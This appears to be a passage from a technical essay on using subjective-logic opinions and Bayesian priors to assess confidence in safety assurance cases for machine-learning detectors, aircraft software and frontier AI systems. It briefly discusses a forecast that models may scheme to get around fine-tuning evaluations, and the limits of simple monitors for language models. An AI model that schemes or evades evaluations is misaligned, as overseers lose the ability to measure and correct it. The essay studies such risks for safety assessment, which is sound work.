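This triple applies to the claim that the detector will find the next cone, provided that cone resembles the ones in the test. While the detector is running, the researchers count video frames instead. A frame fails if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If ten frames in a row pass, the triple for the claim that the next frame will pass is (0.83, 0, 0.17).

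The easiest mistake with these formulas is to attach the triple for the next cone to a claim about the detector's recall, the share of real cones it finds. For example, an assurance case might claim that recall is at least 95%. Herd and Heinemann use their triple for a claim about the model's performance, and a reader could easily assume that it covers such a threshold.

The formulas don't include the threshold, so they give the same triple for "recall is at least 90%" and "recall is at least 99%", although the test strongly supports the first claim and practically refutes the second. They also count every missed cone as evidence against the claim. A detector with a recall of exactly 95% would miss about 122 of 2,440 cones, so a test with only 106 misses is evidence that recall is higher than 95%.

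The probability that recall is at least 95% is the area under the Beta curve to the right of 0.95, which a spreadsheet can calculate as 1 − BETA.DIST(0.95, 2335, 107, TRUE). Herd and Heinemann don't make this calculation, but their counts give the following values.

| Claim | Probability, given the test |
|---|---|
| Recall is at least 94% | above 0.999 |
| Recall is at least 95% | 0.93 |
| Recall is at least 96% | 0.18 |
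| Recall is at least 97% | below 0.001 |

Having little data also affects the two kinds of claim differently. For the detectors tested on 25 and 2,500 cones, the projected probabilities of finding the next cone are fairly close, at 0.93 and 0.96, but the probability that recall is at least 95% is 0.38 for the first and 0.99 for the second.

An assessor who fully accepts the Beta curve could write the 95% claim as the triple (0.93, 0.07, 0). The flat starting curve gave this claim a probability of 0.05 before the test, but with 2,440 cones that curve has little effect on the result.

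### Test data that don't match the road

In the count formulas, *u* depends only on *W* and the number of observations. If the testers had photographed 244 cones ten times each from almost the same spot, they would have learned little more than from one photograph of each, but *u* would have fallen from 0.008 to 0.0008. It would have fallen just as far if they had taken every picture on one sunny afternoon.

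The formulas treat the test as a series of coin tosses, each with the same chance of success. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS* that this chance is rarely constant for software based on machine learning, because its performance depends so much on its surroundings. Their method divides a system's operating conditions into situations and keeps a separate triple for each. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight situations.

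Suppose, for illustration, that the testers had photographed 2,400 of the 2,440 cones by day and 40 at night, and that the detector missed 80 by day and 26 at night. The totals are the same as before, but the separate triples look very different:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cones together | 2,334 | 106 | (0.956, 0.043, 0.001) |
| Day | 2,320 | 80 | (0.966, 0.033, 0.001) |
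| Night | 14 | 26 | (0.333, 0.619, 0.048) |
| Night with rain | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |

The detector misses most cones at night, and nobody has tested it at night in the rain. The combined triple shows neither fact. Applying it to the road also means assuming that night-time cones are as rare there as in the test, where they make up less than 2%. If 30% of the cones on the road appear at night, the projected chance of missing a cone is about 22%, five times the rate in the test. Herd, Kelly and Trapp also calculate an overall figure, but they weight each situation by how often they expect it to occur. When they tried the method on a detector trained on a large set of driving images, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single success rate had masked.

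The counts don't have to be whole numbers. If a car's sensors can't tell for certain whether it is raining, the method divides each success or failure between the situations according to how probable they are. Defining more situations leaves less data for each. Ten yes-or-no conditions would make 1,024 situations, and 2,440 cones spread evenly among them would leave about two in each, with *u* close to 0.5. An assessor has to decide which conditions are likely to affect the detector, because this can't be determined from the counts.

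Dividing the data doesn't help if somebody labelled the images badly or chose them carelessly. Herd and Heinemann added uncertainty to the cone triple by hand to account for such doubts. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) calculate this added uncertainty from other measurements. They treat recall as primary evidence and use secondary evidence, about the model or its data, to decide how far to trust the recall figure.

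They do this with an operation called trust discounting. Let *t* be the belief that a source is trustworthy. The discounted triple is

- *b*′ = *t*·*b*
- *d*′ = *t*·*d*
- *u*′ = 1 − *t*·(*b* + *d*)

Whatever is subtracted from belief and disbelief is added to uncertainty. If *t* is 1, the triple stays the same, and if *t* is 0, it becomes vacuous. A source known to be bad has the same effect as an unchecked one, because neither provides usable evidence about the claim.

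Herd and Burton's example is software that recognises traffic signs. A self-driving car on a motorway has to recognise construction signs so that it can hand control back to the driver. In a test, the software found 470 of the 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%, which gives the triple (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). The researchers then discounted this triple according to how well calibrated the software was, meaning how closely its stated confidence matched its results. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. A perfect score is 0, and the software scored 0.004. This gave a belief of 0.995 that the software was well calibrated, and discounting by that belief raised the uncertainty about recall from 0.004 to about 0.01.

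The discounted triple is equivalent to about 226 observations instead of 480. Its Beta curve is therefore wider, and the lower end of the range that Herd and Burton report drops from 0.956 to 0.94. They conclude that a cautious engineer should assume a recall of at most 94%.

Two of their figures seem to be wrong. They give the uncertainty about calibration as 0.0002, but their formula gives 2/482, or about 0.004. They also call their ranges 95% intervals, but the range for the original recall triple contains about 99% of its Beta curve. Correcting both leaves the final lower limit at about 0.94.

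A more serious question is whether calibration should count here at all. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can lead to wrong classifications, but the recall count already includes every sign the software missed in the test. Discounting for calibration could therefore penalise the software twice. Herd and Burton say it will take experiments to find out how well the discounted curves represent the real statistical uncertainty.

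Their third step, on the coverage of the test data, is easier to justify. An engineer lists the conditions the car might meet, such as fog, wet roads and low light, and checks how many combinations of them appear in the data. Herd and Burton didn't measure coverage for the traffic signs, but they calculated how different values would affect the lower limit for recall. It falls to 0.91 with 99% coverage and to 0.70 with 90%. A gap in the data thus lowers the limit far more than the calibration errors did. However, the calculation gives all combinations equal weight, so a missing combination that drivers meet every day lowers the limit no more than one they meet once in ten years.

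The same operation works for a claim with a threshold. Suppose an assessor has a belief of 0.8 that the images of cones are representative of real roads. The triple for "recall is at least 95%" then changes from (0.93, 0.07, 0) to (0.74, 0.06, 0.20). The 0.8 is a judgement, but a reviewer can see it and challenge it.

### What to ask an expert

For many claims there is no series of trials. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* discusses the claim that a company will take its AI system offline within a day if the system turns out to be unsafe. The evidence is a successful test of the company's emergency procedure. An expert who thinks the test went well might have a belief of 0.9 that the staff know how to shut the system down, but a belief of only 0.3 that the company would do it, because the executives would lose a lot of money and might hesitate.

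Both judgements use the same evidence, so an expert should always be asked how far a particular piece of evidence supports a particular claim, rather than how good the evidence is. The expert's form should state both the evidence and the claim. If someone later rewords the claim, the expert should judge again how far the evidence supports it.

Herd and colleagues build this rule into the mathematics of their method for calculating confidence in whole assurance arguments. They ask for one opinion about whether the evidence is sound and two about whether the claim is true, first if the evidence is sound and then if it is not. An expert can be certain that the emergency test took place exactly as described and still doubt that it supports the claim about the executives.

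If a claim is only that a model scored below some level in an evaluation, the recorded score proves it and no judgement is needed. But assurance cases usually need claims about what the model will do, or fail to do, once people are using it, and then somebody has to judge how well the evaluation represents real use.

Experts also tend to mix the evidence with what they believed beforehand. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adopts two measures that help to separate them. The first is the difference between a claim's probability with the evidence and its probability without it, and the second is the logarithm of their ratio. Suppose an expert thought it 90% likely that the company would act within a day and, after the emergency test, thinks it 92% likely. The difference is 0.02, so the test contributed very little. If the expert had gone from 30% to 70%, the difference would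 be 0.40, although the final probability is lower. In an opinion, the expert's prior view belongs in the base rate. Entering 0.92 as belief would credit the test with confidence the expert already had.

Lohn's suggestion of asking separately about the evidence for a claim and the evidence against it helps here too. The first answer is *b*, the second is *d*, and the remainder is *u*. The two answers may add up to much less than one, and the assessor should tell an expert who knows little that this is fine. If they add up to more than one, the expert has counted something twice or is giving probabilities instead, and the assessor should ask again. The second question also makes it harder for an expert who wants the system to pass to ignore evidence against the claim.

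### Words instead of numbers

Many experts would rather choose a phrase than a number. Jøsang gives an example of a table with nine levels of likelihood and five levels of certainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". An assessor first decides what each phrase means as a number. The likelihood then gives the projected probability P, the certainty gives *u*, and the other two numbers follow:

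*b* = P − *a*·*u* and *d* = 1 − *b* − *u*

Suppose that "unlikely" means P = 0.3 and "very uncertain" means *u* = 0.75. With a base rate of 1/3, an expert who chooses both phrases has a belief of 0.05, a disbelief of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.75. With a base rate of 2/3, belief would be 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is impossible. When an expert has so little evidence, the probability must stay near the base rate, so it can't fall from 2/3 to 0.3. Jøsang recommends removing such combinations from the table before anyone can choose them.

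Each organisation chooses the numbers behind the phrases. Jøsang expects practical tables to look like the scales that intelligence analysts already use, and suggests that psychological experiments could also supply the values. Cyra and Górski's grid, which they later tried out in an experiment, is another table of this kind, but its verdict is *b*/(*b* + *d*), which leaves out the base rate.

The two tables can turn the same answers into different triples. If an expert's first answer corresponds to 0.7 and the second to an uncertainty of 0.5, Cyra and Górski's version gives the triple (0.35, 0.15, 0.5). Jøsang's version with a base rate of 0.5 gives (0.45, 0.05, 0.5), which has a third as much disbelief. The expert therefore needs to know whether the first question is about how likely the claim is or which way the evidence points.

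### Starting from a stated probability

Often an assessor has only a probability from an expert who is no longer available, or from a published survey. The triple can't be worked out from that number alone, because many triples have the same projected probability, even if everyone agrees on the base rate. The requirement that *b* and *d* can't be negative does set a limit:

*u* is at most the smaller of P/*a* and (1 − P)/(1 − *a*)

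If an expert states a probability of 0.7 and their base rate is 0.5, the uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 0.6. If they state 0.99 with the same base rate, it could be at most 0.02. An expert who says 99% is therefore also claiming to have a lot of evidence, unless their base rate was already high.

The expert may also have meant a belief, not a probability. Lohn considers someone who is "20% certain" of a catastrophe, which an analyst could write as (0.2, 0.8, 0) or as (0.2, 0, 0.8). With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability is 0.2 for the first triple and 0.6 for the second, so if the analyst picks one without asking the expert, the result depends mostly on the analyst's guess.

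If the expert can still answer, one more question is enough to determine the three numbers. Suppose an expert gives a claim a probability of 0.7, with a base rate of 0.5, and also says that its plausibility (belief plus uncertainty, *b* + *u*) is 0.9. Disbelief is then 0.1. Since *b* + 0.5*u* = 0.7 and *b* + *u* = 0.9, uncertainty is 0.4 and belief is 0.5.

### Discounting an unreliable expert

An expert may report no uncertainty and yet not know the subject well. Lohn's remedy is the same trust discounting that Herd and Burton use for test data, with the expert's reliability as *t*. If the expert's triple is (0.2, 0.8, 0) and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, the discounted triple is

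(0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3) = (0.06, 0.24, 0.7)

The discount doesn't change the balance of the evidence, since 0.06/(0.06 + 0.24) is still 0.2, but it moves the projected probability, P, towards the base rate. With a base rate of 0.5, P rises from 0.2 to 0.41, so trusting the expert less doubles the estimated probability of a catastrophe. With a base rate of 0.01, P falls to 0.067. Neither change comes from new evidence about catastrophes, and an analyst who reported only P would find it hard to explain either one.

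Someone also has to choose the 30%. Lohn suggests that it may be easier to judge whether experts are reliable than whether their claims are true, as it can be with witnesses in court. This seems reasonable for an expert with a record of similar assessments, because the analyst can count how many were right. If 12 out of 15 were right, the count formulas give a belief of 12/17, or about 0.71, in the expert's reliability. Few people have such a record for new kinds of AI system, so the reliability figure will usually be another judgement.

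Analysts should also avoid discounting twice. If an expert has already reported a large *u* because their knowledge is limited, discounting their opinion again for that reason makes the evidence look weaker than it is. A separate discount makes more sense for problems the expert hasn't considered or won't admit, such as a financial interest in the result.

### Language models as experts

Human experts are expensive, and two panels may give different answers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes an attempt to replace the experts with a language model, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer a question separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, until they roughly agree. The researchers ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy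 gave a probability. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose answers had changed little between rounds.

The researchers validated the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All appeared after December 1, 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans' final predictions could draw on months of later news. The panel was wrong more often when the copies disagreed more, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

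This is encouraging but limited evidence. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans did, and cautious forecasts can be well calibrated without being very informative. Someone who always gives the long-run average is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish one case from another. Forecasting questions also have answers that eventually become known, whereas we may never find out whether a claim in an assurance case was true.

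The researchers then asked the panel about defeaters, which are specific doubts that would weaken a safety case if justified. The case argued that an AI system couldn't help people carry out serious cyberattacks. The panel gave a probability of 73% that attackers' own datasets would undermine the evaluation of the system, 69% that serious attacks might stay undisclosed, and only 19% that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, the extra training that evaluators use to bring out hidden abilities. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of each estimate was between four and seven percentage points.

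Such stable results make the method easy to reproduce, but they don't mean the panel had much evidence. All 50 copies learned from the same data, so they may share the same mistakes, and running another 50 would add almost no new evidence. The spread of their answers is therefore a poor substitute for *u*.

In the validation, the researchers also drew a range around each forecast by treating it as if it came from ten observations. Applied to the 73% estimate, with a flat starting curve, this would mean 7.3 favourable and 2.7 unfavourable observations and a triple of about (0.61, 0.23, 0.17). The uncertainty would be 2/12 for every question, however much information the model had about it. With 100 observations instead of ten, it would be about 0.02. An assessor who wants a triple from such a panel needs to ask the model about the evidence instead of converting its probabilities.

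Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, ran a more basic test by asking seven models for the probability of a claim and, separately, of its opposite. The two answers should add up to one. For GPT-4o-mini, the model in the Delphi panel, the sum was off by more than ten percentage points for 53% of the claims. For the larger GPT-4o, the figure was 59%, on a smaller set of claims. The models also made mistakes when one claim was a narrower version of another. GPT-4o gave the narrower claim a lower probability, as it should, in only 66% of cases.

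These error rates may be out of date, because all seven models are from 2024 or earlier and today's models are far more capable. The test is still worth repeating with any model an assessor plans to use, because it is cheap to run and doesn't require knowing whether the claims are true.

The probabilities a model gives to a claim and its opposite should sum to 1. If it gives 0.4 and 0.3, the 0.3 shortfall is an inconsistency and may have nothing to do with missing evidence, so it should not be treated as uncertainty and written as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The same method would make *u* equal to −0.2 if the model gave 0.6 to both sides of another claim.

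Freedman and Toni also tried a method closer to asking for evidence on each side. The model wrote an argument for the claim and one against it, then arguments for and against each of those, and rated the strength of all six. A program combined these ratings with the model's rating of the claim itself to produce one probability. Llama 3 became more consistent, with the share of sums off by more than ten points falling from 94% to 72%, but for GPT-4o-mini the share rose from 53% to 57%. An assessor could keep the ratings for the two sides separate, which would at least have the form of a belief and a disbelief. The assessor would still have to check each argument against the test reports, since a model can write a persuasive argument about tests that nobody has run.

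## Setting the base rate for when evidence is missing

The base rate, *a*, is the only part of an opinion that doesn't come from evidence about the claim, yet it can decide the result. If there is any evidence at all, P = *b* + *a*·*u* can be rearranged to show how much the base rate counts:

P = (1 − *u*) · *b*/(*b* + *d*) + *u* · *a*

The projected probability, P, is a weighted average of the share of the evidence that favours the claim, *b*/(*b* + *d*), and the base rate, *a*. The weights are 1 − *u* and *u*. For the detector tested on 2,440 cones, *u* is about 0.001, so moving the base rate from 0 to 1 changes the projected probability of finding the next cone by only about 0.001. For a vacuous opinion, *u* is 1, so P equals whatever base rate was chosen.

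### Three ways to reduce a triple to one number

To turn a triple into a single probability, an analyst can use the default base rate of 0.5, use a base rate they have a reason for, or leave out the uncertainty and calculate *b*/(*b* + *d*), as Lohn does. The table applies each method to three triples, with 0.01 as the example base rate for the second method.

| Claim | Triple | *b*/(*b* + *d*) | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.01 |
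|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) | 0.25 | 0.499 | 0.011 |
| Star on the die | (1/6, 2/6, 3/6) | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.172 |
| Next cone found | (0.956, 0.043, 0.001) | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.956 |

For the cones, the choice makes no practical difference. For the catastrophe, the same evidence gives anything from about 1% to about 50%.

Dividing out the uncertainty, as Lohn's formula does, still uses a base rate. It is equivalent to setting *a* to the balance of the evidence, *b*/(*b* + *d*). The weighted average then combines that number with itself, so P is also *b*/(*b* + *d*). This is harmless for a well-tested claim. For the catastrophe, it means taking a base rate of 0.25 from evidence that weighs less than a hundredth of one observation. For the die, it gives 1/3, but someone who knew that the maker puts exactly one star on each die would use a base rate of 0 for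 the unseen sides and answer 1/6.

Approaches other than subjective logic also need a base rate. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* takes up a suggestion by Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin that evidence is a function from a prior probability, held before an observation, to a posterior probability, held after it. On this view, evidence gives a probability only when combined with a prior. If a report reduces belief, disbelief and uncertainty to one number without stating the base rate, the reader should work out which base rate the author used.

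### Records of comparable systems

The best source for a base rate is usually a record of how similar things turned out. In Jøsang's example, a stranger walks into a clinic. Before any examination, the doctor's opinion on whether the stranger has a certain infection is vacuous, and a base rate of 0.5 would make infection as likely as not. Health statistics for the local population give a much lower and better figure, which other people can check, unlike a hunch.

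Someone still has to choose which past systems to use for the base rate. Suppose 18 of a company's last 20 cone detectors met their safety limit, but only 30 of 60 detectors from all makers did. The base rate for the company's new detector could then be 0.9 or 0.5. With the triple (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), P is 0.86 using the first base rate and 0.70 using the second, so a manager who requires at least 0.8 would approve the detector only with the first. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. More data about either group wouldn't solve it, because the disagreement is about which group should set the base rate.

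The problem is worse for new AI systems. A company's last language model is the obvious comparison for its next one, but the next one may have new abilities, and the safety claim is often about those abilities. For catastrophes caused by AI, there are no past cases from which to set a base rate.

A record can also make systems look safer than they are. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks proved to be free of safety faults after long use, then lowering that figure somewhat out of caution about the data. Some caution is justified because a fault that nobody has triggered does not appear in the record.

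### A prior that somebody has argued for

When no record fits, an assessor can justify a prior using knowledge of how the system was built. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, list independent test results, robustness analyses, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems as possible grounds. They don't expect such evidence to lead to a single correct value. Formal methods for questioning experts can make the judgement more transparent and less biased, but no true prior exists. If several quite different values are defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with each.

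Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose two ways to obtain such a number for aircraft software. They would ask certifiers to imagine 100 programs that had met a given group of objectives in DO-178C, the industry's software standard, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw. They would also count how many such programs have been in use without ever failing that way. They say both methods have weaknesses. For example, certifiers may never hear about the failures of programs they approved, and for rare failures even a long record may contain too few cases to count.

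An argued prior usually draws on facts about the system itself, so it isn't a base rate in the strict sense of a probability before any specific evidence. If an expert sets *a* to 0.9 because a team has formally verified the scanner's software, and then includes the verification in *b* as well, the expert counts the same evidence twice. Putting the verification only in *b* is cleaner, because a reviewer will look for it there and *a* can be kept for what the assessor knew about scanners of this kind in general.

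### The default of 0.5

When nothing better is available, most people who use subjective logic set *a* to 0.5. Herd and Heinemann use this value and a prior weight *W* of 2 for their cone detector, unless knowledge of the field justifies other values. The default treats a claim and its opposite alike, lets two teams compare their results, and prevents a developer from choosing a base rate of 0.95 for an untested product.

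But a base rate of 0.5 isn't neutral. It is far too high in Jøsang's clinic, and it can easily be far too high for a safety claim. With that base rate, an untested claim that a new AI system will never help anyone build a weapon gets a probability of 0.5 only because it must be either true or false.

An assessor who finds 0.5 too generous can choose a lower base rate, and at *a* = 0 the projected probability equals *b*. This expresses caution better than raising disbelief, because readers will take disbelief for evidence against the claim. Herd and colleagues do recommend high disbelief in one case, when an assessor has little data on how likely a claim is to be true if its supporting premise is false. They also want the assessor to document this choice, which is essential because a reader couldn't tell from the triple alone whether the disbelief came from this choice or from a failed test.

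### Dividing a claim into parts

The default of 0.5 is a special case of a general rule. Jøsang lists all *k* possible basic states and gives each a base rate of 1/*k*, so a claim that covers *n* of them gets *n*/*k*. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) calls the base rate "relative atomicity", meaning the share of the basic states that the claim contains.

The base rate depends on how the assessor lists the possible states. If one assessor lists "safe" and "unsafe" for the X-ray scanner, the base rate for "safe" is 1/2. Another might list four states: no fault, a software fault only, an interlock fault only, and both faults. Only the first of these is safe, so the base rate for "safe" is now 1/4, even though both assessors have the same information about the scanner.

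Assurance cases make this worse because they work by dividing claims. Suppose a main claim is true only if ten independent subclaims are all true, and nobody has tested any of them. If each subclaim has a base rate of 0.5, the main claim has a base rate of 0.5^10, or about 0.001. If the author had left the main claim undivided, its base rate would have been 0.5. A more thorough author therefore gets a base rate about 500 times lower for the same system and the same lack of evidence.

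The error can also favour the developer. Suppose a system is safe if at least one of ten independent safeguards works, and nobody has tested any of them. The default then gives a probability of 0.999 that the system is safe. The developer could raise that figure by listing an eleventh untested safeguard.

The triple of belief, disbelief and uncertainty doesn't have this problem. When Herd and colleagues assigned a vacuous opinion to every piece of evidence in an example argument, the opinion on the main claim was also vacuous, (0, 0, 1). Dividing a claim therefore creates no evidence and changes only the base rate, and so the projected probability P. This is a good reason not to report P for a mostly untested argument.

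The principle of indifference holds that possibilities are equally probable if there is no reason to favour any of them. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes objected with the example of a book whose colour we don't know. We have no reason to think it red rather than not red, so the principle gives red a probability of ½. The same reasoning gives ½ for black and ½ for blue, but the book can be only one of these colours, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

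The same problem arises for quantities, such as the cone detector's miss rate. Without evidence, two assessors can both say they are indifferent and still assign different base rates to the claim that the miss rate is below 5%. One who treats it as a yes-or-no claim assigns 0.5, while one who starts from the flat curve over miss rates assigns 0.05.

The principle of indifference works well for an ordinary die because we know that the six sides are physically alike, and people have rolled a lot of dice. The subclaims of an assurance case have no such symmetry, since their number depends on how the author divided the argument. A sensible precaution is to choose a base rate for the main claim first and then check that the subclaims' base rates are consistent with it. For the main claim to have a base rate of 0.5, ten independent subclaims that must all be true would need base rates of about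 0.93 each.

### How slowly the base rate fades

The prior weight *W* determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh the base rate. Uncertainty falls to one half when the number of observations equals *W*. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) describes a constant in the same place in the formula as a soft threshold, beyond which there is enough evidence to start forming an opinion. With *W* = 2, the threshold is two observations, which seems very low, and for a detector that finds 96% of cones the base rate soon stops mattering.

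It matters for much longer in high-reliability work, where people care about the small chance of failure and not the large chance of success. Suppose that a system has passed *n* trials without failing, and let *a* be the base rate for success on a trial. From the count formulas, the chance of failure on the next trial is

(1 − *a*) · *W*/(*n* + *W*)

After 1,000 failure-free trials with *W* = 2, the estimated probability of failure is 1/1,002, or about 0.0010, for *a* = 0.5. For *a* = 0.01, it is 1.98/1,002, or about 0.0020. The two assessors' estimates of success differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the second assessor expects about twice as many failures. Another million failure-free trials would reduce both failure estimates but leave one about twice the other, because *a* and *n* are in separate factors of the formula.

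More optimistic base rates have a larger effect. The table also shows what happens if the system then fails once, on trial 1,001.

| Base rate for success | Chance of failure after 1,000 successes | After one failure as well | Failure-free trials needed for a chance of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 19,798 |
| 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 9,998 |
| 0.99 | 0.00002 | 0.0010 | 198 |

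An assessor who starts from a base rate of 0.99 needs a fiftieth as many tests as one who starts from 0.5. A single failure brings their estimates much closer together. The base rate therefore has the most influence over systems that have never failed, the kind that developers of safety-critical equipment hope to have.

*W* matters just as much. With *a* = 0.5, the chance of failure after 1,000 successes is about 0.0050 if *W* = 10 and about 0.0005 if *W* = 1. Statisticians call the second setting (*a* = 0.5, *W* = 1) the Jeffreys prior, and Zhao and colleagues note that some regulatory guidance suggests it.

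The figures for *a* = 0.99 are so low because, with *W* = 2, the matching Beta curve gives a probability of about 89% that the system fails in fewer than one trial in a thousand. The flat curve for *a* = 0.5 gives that claim a probability of 0.1%. Few assessors would notice the 89% assumption, because a base rate of 0.99 seems to mean only that the system fails in about one trial in a hundred. An assessor should draw the curve before using the base rate, because an argument for the 0.99 doesn't also justify the 89%.

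### The objection that the single prior has returned

A critic can fairly question what the triple achieves if it still needs a base rate. When nobody has investigated a claim, its base rate and its probability are the same number, so an exact base rate is no easier to justify than an exact probability.

The usual reply is that the base rate is now visible and other people can vary it. With the triple (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), moving *a* from 0.2 to 0.8 moves P only from 0.74 to 0.86. With (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the same change moves P from 0.24 to 0.66. A manager who thinks the assessor's base rate was too generous can quickly substitute another, and the assessor can report a range of results.

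This is a good reply about reporting, but it doesn't remove the prior. When *u* is large, P still depends mostly on an assumption. A Bayesian can also publish a prior and vary it, so the format's advantage is that it makes people state the prior every time. But the format shows only *a*. Few readers will think to ask about *W* or the shape of the curve, although both can change a failure estimate severalfold.

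### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only as much of a prior as they can defend. For example, an assessor might state only 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the worst result for the safety claim. In an early example, Bishop and colleagues calculated worst-case failure probabilities for runs of successful tests.

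In the simplest version, which Rushby and colleagues describe, the assessor argues for a probability *p* that the software has no serious faults. If it does have faults, it fails on each trial with some unknown probability *q*. The chance that it survives *n* trials is then *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*n*, which never drops below *p*, however large *n* is. After *k* trials without failure, the chance of surviving *m* more is

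[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^(*k* + *m*)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*k*]

Since nobody knows *q*, the assessor uses the value that makes this result as small as possible. That value is moderate, low enough that the software could have passed its tests without failing, but high enough to make later failures a real risk. A very high value isn't the worst case because software that failed often would almost certainly have failed during the tests.

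The table compares this method with the default settings of subjective logic after 1,000 failure-free trials.

| Starting assumption | Chance of surviving 1,000 more | Chance of surviving 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5, *W* = 2 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 50% confidence in no serious faults | at least 0.83 | at least 0.60 |
| 95% confidence in no serious faults | at least 0.99 | at least 0.96 |

The first two rows both start from one half. But in the first row, this is the expected success rate under a probability distribution that gives no weight to perfect software. In the second, it is the probability that the software is perfect in the relevant sense.

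This difference helps explain how anyone can certify an airliner. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, note that critical failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, because *n* hours without failure give only about an even chance of another *n*. With 95% prior confidence that there are no critical faults, *n* hours without failure are enough to expect roughly 10*n* more. Certifiers can also approve a few aircraft for the first months and use that experience to justify the next period, so they don't need assurance for the fleet's whole life on the first day.

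However, most of the confidence in the last row of the table comes from the argument. The assessor who was 95% confident that there were no faults could already claim at least 0.95 before any testing, and the 1,000 trials raised that to 0.96.

A detector that misses 4% of cones clearly has faults, so for machine learning the prior has to concern the failure rate rather than the chance of having no faults. Zhao and colleagues work through an example with self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. They assume that developers aim for cars a hundred times safer and that an assessor is 90% confident the developers have succeeded. They then calculate how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

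In the worst case, the cars either only just meet the developers' goal or are only just worse than human drivers. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence (odds of 9 to 1) and needs 95% (19 to 1) then has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles of driving. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. A classical statistical test, which uses no prior, requires 275 million.

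The method is much more demanding once fatalities occur. It needs about 79 billion miles to support a limit 20% better than human drivers after 43 fatalities, while the classical test needs 5 billion. It also never supports a claim stricter than the developers' goal, however far the cars drive, because the assessor has offered no argument for one.

Zhao and colleagues use the same approach to calculate how much a good record in one city counts in another. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles without a fatality in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the cars need no further testing there. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, they need another 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence they need about 170 million. The last figure is more than the first city required, because the assessor's 90% confidence in the design was for the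 first city and applies to the second only through the uncertain comparison between them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit in a smaller example. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, adding 1,000 from an earlier setting raises confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, and adding more makes little difference. Both results suggest caution when borrowing a base rate from a comparable system.

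Stating only part of a prior can greatly increase the number of tests required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. With the flat prior, 4,602 successes are enough. Salako and Muhammad then keep only what the flat prior implies about three ranges of failure probability and assume the worst within each, which raises the requirement to 46,861. The roughly 42,000 extra tests are needed because the analysis no longer assumes a smooth curve, which nobody had defended.

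The method also guarantees less than the word "conservative" suggests. The worst prior for one question may be mild for another, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing it for the second question makes the results too optimistic. If an assessor states too little about the prior, a single failure can reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes will restore it. The calculations above also assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds cases in which more failure-free runs eventually lower the conservative confidence.

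For AI systems, the hardest part is still justifying the prior confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests basing it on a separate safety subsystem, such as a simple monitor that can stop the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it doesn't rely on machine learning. This is reasonable for a car, because stopping is usually safe and a monitor can measure the distance to an obstacle. It is much harder to find an equivalent for a language model that gives advice, because a simple program can't tell whether the advice is dangerous.

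## Combining evidence that agrees, conflicts or arrives later

An assessor usually has several pieces of evidence about the same claim. The X-ray scanner's software has test results and a formal verification, and reports from airports will follow once the scanner is in use. Fusion combines several opinions about one claim into a single opinion. Different fusion formulas can produce very different results from the same inputs, and the right choice depends mainly on whether the sources are independent.

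### Adding independent evidence

Suppose one team runs eight tests on the scanner's software and all of them pass, while another team runs eight different tests and one fails. With a prior weight *W* of 2, the triples are (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Jøsang combines independent opinions like these by cumulative fusion:

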